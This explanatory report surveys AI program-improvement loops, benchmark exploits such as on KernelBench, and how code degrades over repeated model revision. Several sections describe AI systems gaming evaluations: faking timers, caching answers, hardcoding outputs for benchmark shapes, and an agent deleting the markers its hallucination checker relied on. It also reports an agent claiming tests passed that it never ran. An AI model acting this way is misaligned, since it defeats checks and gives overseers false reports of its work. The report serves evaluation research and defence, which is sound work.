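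| Exploit | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers, then converting the result back | 6.4% |
| Replacing the function that measures time | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer doesn't cover | 2.5% |
| Saving the right answer during the correctness check and returning it during the timed test | 1.6% |

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on KernelBench without an evolutionary loop, taking five samples per problem and keeping the fastest correct one. One exploit involved ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input unchanged when it had the benchmark's exact dimensions, and computed ReLU correctly otherwise. Its reported speedup was 374 times.

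The researchers added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller numbers. They also let PyTorch use a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which most modern Nvidia GPUs support, to make it a fairer baseline. Together, these changes lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. Most of this drop came from the change to the baseline. The hidden tests alone affected 11.6 percent of problems, and both changes affected another 2.4 percent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yuxuan Zhu and others, which found that KernelBench overestimated correctness by 31 percent on its simplest problems.

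KernelBench also allows small numerical errors, and *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found that this can let a kernel pass without doing the computation. In the less precise number formats, an answer can be off by 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every number in the right answer is within 0.01 of zero. Two kernels in the study passed this way, although the model had not been optimising against the score. Exploits can therefore appear without selection, and some may be ordinary mistakes that happen to pass.

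### The hallucination experiment

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found an exploit when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, the agent wrote that six software tests had passed, although it had run none.

The researchers scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could get up to one point for having no invented tool use in its logs, and then up to one more for using real tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average across the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

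To detect invented results, the agent's code added markers to the conversation record whenever it actually used a tool. The model saw these markers and tended to copy them when it made up a tool call. A hidden function searched the model's own text for the markers, and any match meant the agent had hallucinated.

Over 150 iterations, one line of agents reached a score of 1.67 out of 2.0 without exploiting the evaluator. It improved the record of tool use, then tried ways to remove invented tool calls from the model's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the researchers found that it still invented tool calls. The saved code change showed that the agent had stopped adding the markers that the checking function used to detect these calls, although its instructions said not to change them.

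The code change looks like routine tidying. According to a comment in it, the new version uses a structured format instead of text markers. Nothing in the change shows whether the model meant to defeat the test, and the effect on selection would be the same either way.

Hiding the checking function from the agents made exploits less frequent but did not prevent them. The markers were part of the code that the agents could rewrite, so the test still depended on evidence the agents produced.

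### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is a stricter validity check. Checking that a schedule contains each of the 100 transactions exactly once would have stopped both scheduling exploits. Beck and colleagues added several such checks after finding exploits on a purely mathematical problem about sums and differences of sets. Their evaluator now calculates the score itself, compares it with the score the program reports, and requires distinct whole numbers. It also rejects very large numbers, because adding two of them can overflow the computer's number format and give a wrong result without warning.

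Rerunning the winning program in a clean process, with fresh memory and an unmodified timer, protects against leftover answers and altered timing functions. Oved and colleagues kept the extra compute low by retesting a program only if it would have become its run's best valid program, which took about six retests per run instead of 200. Rerunning in a clean process doesn't help when the scoring rule itself is wrong, as it was on Cloudcast.

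An independent implementation of the scoring rule can catch that kind of error if it takes its data from the original problem rather than the submission. But it can still share a mistake with the first version if both follow the same faulty specification. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose reference programs always return zero. On those problems, a kernel that returns zero without computing anything gives the right answer, and comparing it with a second correct implementation would not help.

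Hidden tests caught most of the kernel exploits, but one kernel for calculating an average loss passed them all even though it matched the target values to the wrong axis of a table. The errors almost cancelled out because the table had more than a billion random entries. Hidden tests also become less useful if a loop reports which ones failed, because later proposals can adapt to them.

Withholding details from the prompt can also help prevent exploits. When the researchers removed the test inputs and exact dimensions from the prompt for four problems where exploits had survived, the new kernels no longer used those exploits. But knowing the exact dimensions can also make legitimate kernels faster. One was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly because its code was written for exactly 64 channels.

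Reading the winning program can also reveal exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* has a second agent review every program that passes the evaluator, and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of new programs. Such reviews are imperfect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked two language models to judge 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged six of the kernels, and another 42 were flagged by just one of them. A manual review found that only four of the six were exploits.

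Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds need a strict boundary around the evaluator. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the agent can read validation results, including expected answers, but it can change only the scaffold and its own workspace. The scoring code runs outside the agent's sandbox.

An agent can copy answers, or something close to them, into the scaffold. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly wrote the pattern of crashes in a secure-code benchmark's search tasks into the scaffold, which is on the border between overfitting and an exploit. Another evolved scaffold used an exploit to get a perfect score on 30 tasks where the original scored 46.7%. The system therefore judges security on tasks outside the set the loop optimises.

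### Patching the evaluator

Supporters of these loops can reply that every exploit described here is now known, and that most have a simple fix. A loop that finds a flaw has also done some useful testing. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) makes this testing deliberate, with one agent attacking a benchmark and another repairing it. For KernelBench, the researchers also collected 15 known exploit strategies from public reports. They count an attack as successful if it passes the correctness check with a reported speedup above 12x, and they test the same set of kernels against each version of the defences.

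This is a good way to check that old flaws stay fixed, but it can't show that no others remain. A threshold of 12 times would also miss an exploit as modest as OpenEvolve's 13 percent. People had been repairing KernelBench since early 2025, and researchers were still finding exploits in July 2026. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that when an evaluator and the system it scores adapt to each other, they can converge on exploits that are harder to detect. It recommends outside human judgements or rigorous adversarial testing to prevent this.

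Patching works best when people can write down everything that makes an answer valid. For the 26 circles, 429 inequalities are enough. Nobody has a comparable list for a data-centre simulator or a benchmark of coding agents, where the evaluator may be a large program with many hidden assumptions. Physical limits can expose some false results. *SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with the limits of the hardware. A kernel that appears to run faster than the hardware allows must be invalid, but exploits that stay below the limit need another check.

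If people cannot audit the whole evaluator, they can restrict what the evolved program controls. A scheduler could return only a priority for each transaction, while fixed code places all 100 transactions in order of priority. A Cloudcast program could choose the links, while fixed code looks up their prices. FunSearch's cap set program and Magellan's compiler rules already work this way, so a bad proposal can give a poor result but not an invalid one. The restriction also rules out any discovery that needs changes to the fixed code, and it is much harder to apply to a coding agent, which must be able to write almost any program.

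## What happens to code that a model revises again and again

The loops described so far mostly search for one high-scoring program and can discard the rest. If a loop keeps an archive, it can also go back to an earlier program after a bad edit. A team that adds features to a product for years, however, builds each version on the previous one, so a poor design decision stays in the code until somebody removes it. A coding agent that maintains a product normally has to work this way too, continuing from the current version, including its own mistakes.

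### Self-correction in 2023

Researchers first studied repeated revision on single answers. In Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it without any outside information. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) puts the gains from Self-Refine at about 20 percent. Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) also uses the result of trying the answer. According to *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), the model reflects in words on a failed attempt and keeps the lesson in memory for the next one.

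In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, also from 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared having models repair their code with having them write new programs from scratch, using equal compute. With models up to GPT-4, repair brought modest gains that varied widely between sets of problems, and sometimes none. It worked better when a stronger model or a person explained the bug. The models could often fix a bug that had been explained to them, but they were poor at working out what was wrong themselves.

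Running the code can reveal errors that a model misses when it reviews its own program. The model reviews the program with the same knowledge it used to write it, so if it misread the task, it will probably misread it again. A failing test gives it new information by showing which input produced a wrong output. Test results can also guide improvement without further help from a model. In *Exploring the Effect of Genetic Improvement for Large Language Models-Generated Code*, Pinna, Ravalico and colleagues (2025) took programs that four older models had written for 25 problems and evolved them by conventional mutation, using a score that gave credit for nearly correct outputs. This significantly improved the programs in 50 to 75 percent of the cases where a model had not fully solved the problem, but it needed a reasonable first attempt to work from.

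Coding agents now routinely compile and test their work, so most revision already uses execution feedback. Newer models are also better at finding flaws in code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked current agents to review insecure code that they had just written, and on average the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. However, they found these flaws only when asked to review the code.

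### Making the same program faster

Several benchmarks measure how much an agent can improve a program by repeatedly editing and timing it. On KernelBench, the set of 250 GPU tasks, the usual score is the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct kernel that runs faster than PyTorch. In the original experiments of early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 did this for 36 percent of the middle-difficulty tasks in one attempt, and for 72 percent when it had up to ten attempts and received error messages and profiler measurements after each. Some of that gain comes just from having ten chances. Later scores on the benchmark should be read with caution because of the invalid speedups already described.

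AlgoTune, which Press and colleagues released in 2025, covers about 150 numerical routines, such as matrix factorisations, and limits how much the agent can spend instead of how many rounds it gets. Its score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which stops one very large speedup from dominating. If one routine becomes 90 times faster and another doesn't change, the ordinary average is 45.5 but the harmonic mean is about 2. The Java functions at Salesforce would have looked far less impressive on this measure. In the first tests, the average speedup was below two, and the agents mostly made superficial changes instead of finding better algorithms.

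*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that uses whole repositories. It collects optimisations that programmers had made to real open-source packages. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the code from before the optimisation and has to make it faster. An attempt succeeds if the new code passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of the human speedup. About 60 percent of the tasks require edits outside Python.

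Scores on GSO have risen quickly. According to the GSO website, the best model at launch succeeded on fewer than 5 percent of tasks. The GSO team reported in its winter 2025 update that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 percent. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 percent of the 102 tasks and GPT-5.5 at 40.2 percent, and stronger models have come out since. The GSO leaderboard also publishes scores adjusted for deceptive optimisations.

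An attempt on GSO can contain many edits, but the benchmark scores only the final code, so it doesn't measure what each further round adds. *PerfAgent*'s gains on GSO suggest that persistence helps, although some of those gains may come from its profiler.

### When further rounds stop helping

Agyekum and Santos measured progress by round. They studied files describing cloud servers and storage that a language model wrote and then repaired up to five times. After each round, a scanner called Checkov checked the files against a list of security rules and returned the failures to the model. They analysed 5,968 of these repair histories, produced by two models from around 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large.

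The best-so-far pass rate rose from 73 to 83 percent over the five rounds. The latest version's pass rate peaked at 83.4 percent in the fourth round and fell to 82.6 percent in the fifth. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three rounds. The fall is small, and some of it may come from the mix of tasks, because a history ends once the code passes every check, leaving the hardest cases. Agyekum and Santos's more important point is that a best-so-far score can never go down, so it hides any damage from later edits. Code improvement loops usually report this kind of score, which is fair for a search that can return any program it has found but misleading for a product that ships its latest version.

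They also counted how often a repair broke a security check that had passed before. Regressions occurred in 13.8 percent of cases on an inclusive count and in 3.3 percent on a strict one. Suppose a file describes two encrypted storage buckets, and a repair leaves only one of them encrypted. The inclusive count treats this as a regression, but the strict count doesn't, because the check still passes for the bucket that is still encrypted. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower figure, but a lost encryption setting is a real fault, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

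### Extending one's own code

The most direct test of long-run revision is Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026). It has 36 problems, each split into three to eight stages called "checkpoints", for 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. It then has to support JavaScript and C++, then search by code structure, then fix matches automatically, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that assumed Python throughout its first version has to rewrite much of it.

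At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its own previous code, but none of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only how the program behaves from outside, so the agent has to choose the internal design. It never sees the tests. To pass a checkpoint, the program must pass the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed a problem without failing a checkpoint. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8 percent of checkpoints. To pass a checkpoint, code must also pass the tests from earlier ones, so a bug from the second checkpoint can fail every later one. Without the older tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent. Each checkpoint's core tests cover only the behaviour that the requirements state or show. Across all models, the pass rate on these tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5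 percent at the end.

The researchers also measured two kinds of decline in the code. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. "Erosion" measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

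Suppose a program has one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 25, and ten small ones, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 5. The large function has a mass of 250 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 250/450, or 0.56. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 121 lines and a complexity of 30, erosion rises to 0.62. If it instead puts the feature in a separate function with 25 lines and a complexity of 6, the program can pass the same tests, but erosion falls to 0.52.

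Agents usually made the first choice. Erosion rose during 77 percent of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7, though a program that does more will naturally contain more of them. In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. By the end it had a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven command-line options, where one helper function would have been enough.

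### How people's code compares

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories and 13,667 of their past versions. The human code had an average verbosity of 0.19 and erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' code. Little-known hobby projects and famous frameworks scored about the same. Erosion also rose in 53 percent of the human repositories, but much more slowly. It rose by 0.005 per sampled version in the median human repository, compared with 0.026 per checkpoint in the agents' code.

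The difference is large, but the comparison isn't like for like. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while a single saved change to a repository may correct one line. The verbosity rules also target habits the researchers had seen in agents' code, so they will catch fewer of people's bad habits. A fairer test would give human programmers the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from human code, with 48 tasks built from successive releases of seven Python projects. The agent receives the old version and the release notes, and has to implement every change in the new one. The human solution edits 21 files on average, and an average of 874 tests check the result. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8 percent of the single issues in SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9 percent of the *SWE-EVO* tasks.

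Le and colleagues give 25 percent, by GPT-5.4, as the best result, but in their table GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 39.6 percent with one scaffold and 4.2 percent with another. With 48 tasks, a score of 25 percent has a margin of error from about 15 to 39 percent. The tasks that no model solved combined about 15 separate sets of changes on average, and the easiest ones fewer than two, so the amount of coordinated work seems to make a release hard. But each task starts from good code and asks for only one step, and the benchmark doesn't measure code quality, so it can't show what happens when an agent has to build on its own earlier work.

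Orlanski and colleagues cite another benchmark, EvoClaw, that does chain an agent's changes together. Pass rates there fell from 80 to 38 percent.

### Security flaws over ten rounds

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on ten short C and Java programs for sensitive jobs such as storing passwords. The researchers first confirmed with automatic tools and expert review that none had a known flaw. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, with each revision becoming the input for the next and no human intervention. The researchers checked the resulting 400 programs with the same mix of tools and manual review.

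| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve this code" | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. In one case, the model, asked to make the code faster, removed a bounds check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory manager with several serious bugs. Requests for better security helped in 27 percent of rounds, mostly the first three. Later the model tended to add layers of encryption that didn't fit together, or to replace standard library functions with its own.

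Shukla and colleagues report a 37.6 percent rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but this figure appears only in their paper's abstract, without the counts behind it. Longer programs have more places for a vulnerability, and requests for features add the most code. The researchers found that vulnerabilities rose with complexity (a correlation of 0.64), but they don't report vulnerabilities per line.

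*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* repeated the experiment with newer models and 24 programs in Python and Java. With GPT-4o, 43.7 percent of the chains of ten revisions ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The share was 10.5 percent with GPT-5 nano, 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3. Part of that drop comes from counting only serious flaws for the newer models. These shares also leave out the chains that got better. The average number of serious flaws per program rose by 0.13 for GPT-5 nano, hardly changed for Claude and fell by 0.13 for DeepSeek. For these three models, the evidence that repeated revision generally makes code less secure is weak.

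But the automatic scanner may have missed some of the damage. A language model reviewed the same programs and found more reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, at the end than at the start in 42 to 53 percent of the chains. On average, though, these problems increased only for Claude.

### Why passing tests can hide decline

Tests check a program's current behaviour. An agent that copies a block of code and changes one word can pass them as easily as one that reorganises the program so that both cases share the same code. The copying causes problems later, when a bug in the copied block needs fixing in several places and the agent finds only some of them. On SlopCodeBench, the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, even though the agents were changing a smaller share of the code. Harder requirements could also explain some of that increase.

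The reasons behind code also get lost, because code records what a program does but often not why. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, a model asked to simplify a database program deleted a function that checked users' input. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database queries had a second protection, but the program had lost a safeguard that somebody had added on purpose. An agent that starts every session without the earlier conversation is especially likely to make this mistake. The runs that kept restoring deleted lines may have had a similar problem, since the code didn't show why a line had been deleted.

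Agents also copy existing flaws. Sun and colleagues gave agents the same task in two versions of a real C or C++ project, one where similar code was secure and one where it lacked a protection such as a bounds check. Over 20 such pairs, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percent lower on average when the nearby code was insecure. The five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this is a weakness of current agents. When the researchers asked agents to explain an insecure choice, the agents cited another part of the code as their example in 76.5 percent of cases. The drop was much smaller, 3.4 percent, when agents wrote new web applications that were separate from the insecure ones beside them.

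Maintainers usually want changes to follow the existing style, which makes the copying hard to prevent. Sun and colleagues found that security warnings reduced it but didn't stop it. Their experiment covered only one round of changes, so it did not test whether a codebase gets steadily worse over many rounds, though that is a reasonable inference.

Design quality and test results can also give opposite rankings of models. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reports the share of tasks each model solved and the share it solved with a design that also met the benchmark's standards of taste. GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks, 56.8 percent, but solved only 15.9 percent of tasks with a good design. Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5 percent of tasks, and 29.1 percent with a good design.

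### Prompts, checks and stronger models

Defenders of AI-written code can reply that nobody asked these agents for clean code. Orlanski and colleagues tried that. One prompt listed the wasteful habits to avoid, and another required a written plan before any code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models at two levels of reasoning effort, all with 196 checkpoints:

| Code | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
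|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid waste | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.5, told to plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
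| Human repositories, average | Not applicable | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Changing the prompt affected code quality more than using a newer model did. When told to avoid waste, GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the human average and about the same verbosity. It also passed 11 fewer checkpoints than it did without that instruction, though two other models lost only three or none. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that prompts make the initial code better but don't slow its decline. That held in most of their tests, but GPT-5.4's code got cleaner from start to finish with the same prompt.

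Stronger models have barely raised the strict pass rate. GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. It writes much less redundant code, but still puts too much logic into a few large functions. The verbosity figures may be unreliable, because the leaderboard's separate counts of wasteful lines don't match its definition of verbosity.

Another option is to run automatic checks between rounds, though their value depends on what they cover. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* compared several methods with GPT-5 nano, using a language model to find security problems that a scanner misses. Without protection, 12.5 percent of revision chains ended with more of these hidden problems. Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own work, hardly helped, at 10.4 percent, though it changed more lines than any other method. When a scanner rejected every revision in which it detected a new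 flaw, the share rose to 20.8 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan led the model to make bolder changes. If each method had 96 chains, as the percentages imply, the increase was from 12 chains to 20, which could easily be due to chance.

The system proposed in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* did clearly better, at 2.1 percent. Before each revision, it lists the functions and checks that protect the program, and it rejects any edit that removes one. It rejected about 39 percent of proposed edits and completed 77 percent of the requested changes, so some of the added safety comes from changing less. The tests covered only single files of up to 392 lines.

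Agents could also learn from their own repairs. According to *PRECEPT* (2026), agents often reintroduce a type of vulnerability they fixed in an earlier session, and published rules for secure coding don't reliably prevent this. The agents in *PRECEPT* instead build a library of written principles from their repairs. Developers can read these libraries, which also worked with other agents and models.

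The obvious remedy is to set aside some rounds for refactoring, as careful programmers do. Refactoring means improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour. SlopCodeBench has no such rounds because it asks for a new feature at every checkpoint. Refactoring rounds would also carry a risk, because in the cloud configuration files that Agyekum and Santos studied, restructuring caused the failure in 79 percent of the repairs that broke a security check.

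### What nobody has measured over months of use

None of these studies follows a product that agents have maintained for months. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations still mostly measure short-term success, although real software also has to remain secure, reliable and easy to change. Orlanski and colleagues came closest by comparing 321 human repositories before and after January 2024, as coding assistants spread. Erosion was slightly higher afterwards in 59 percent of them. But nobody recorded which changes a model had written, and erosion tends to rise as repositories age, with or without assistants.

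It is also unknown how much the decline in these measures matters. A large, repetitive function may be hard for a person to work with but not for a model that can reread it in seconds. Researchers could test this by cleaning up an agent's code halfway through a SlopCodeBench problem, then having the same agent finish the problem from both the original and the cleaned-up code. If the agent passed more checkpoints or cost less to run when it started from the cleaned-up code, that would show that the decline does measurable harm.

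A company could run an equivalent study by randomly assigning similar parts of a product to agents working alone, agents with human review, and people. Every month, each group would make the same kind of small change, and the company would record how long it took, how many faults reached users, how much of the code had to be undone or rewritten, and how much time reviewers spent. The agent-written code for such a study already exists. Sun and colleagues cite Google's statement that agents generate 75 percent of its new code, and a 2026 survey in which 68 percent of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents every day.
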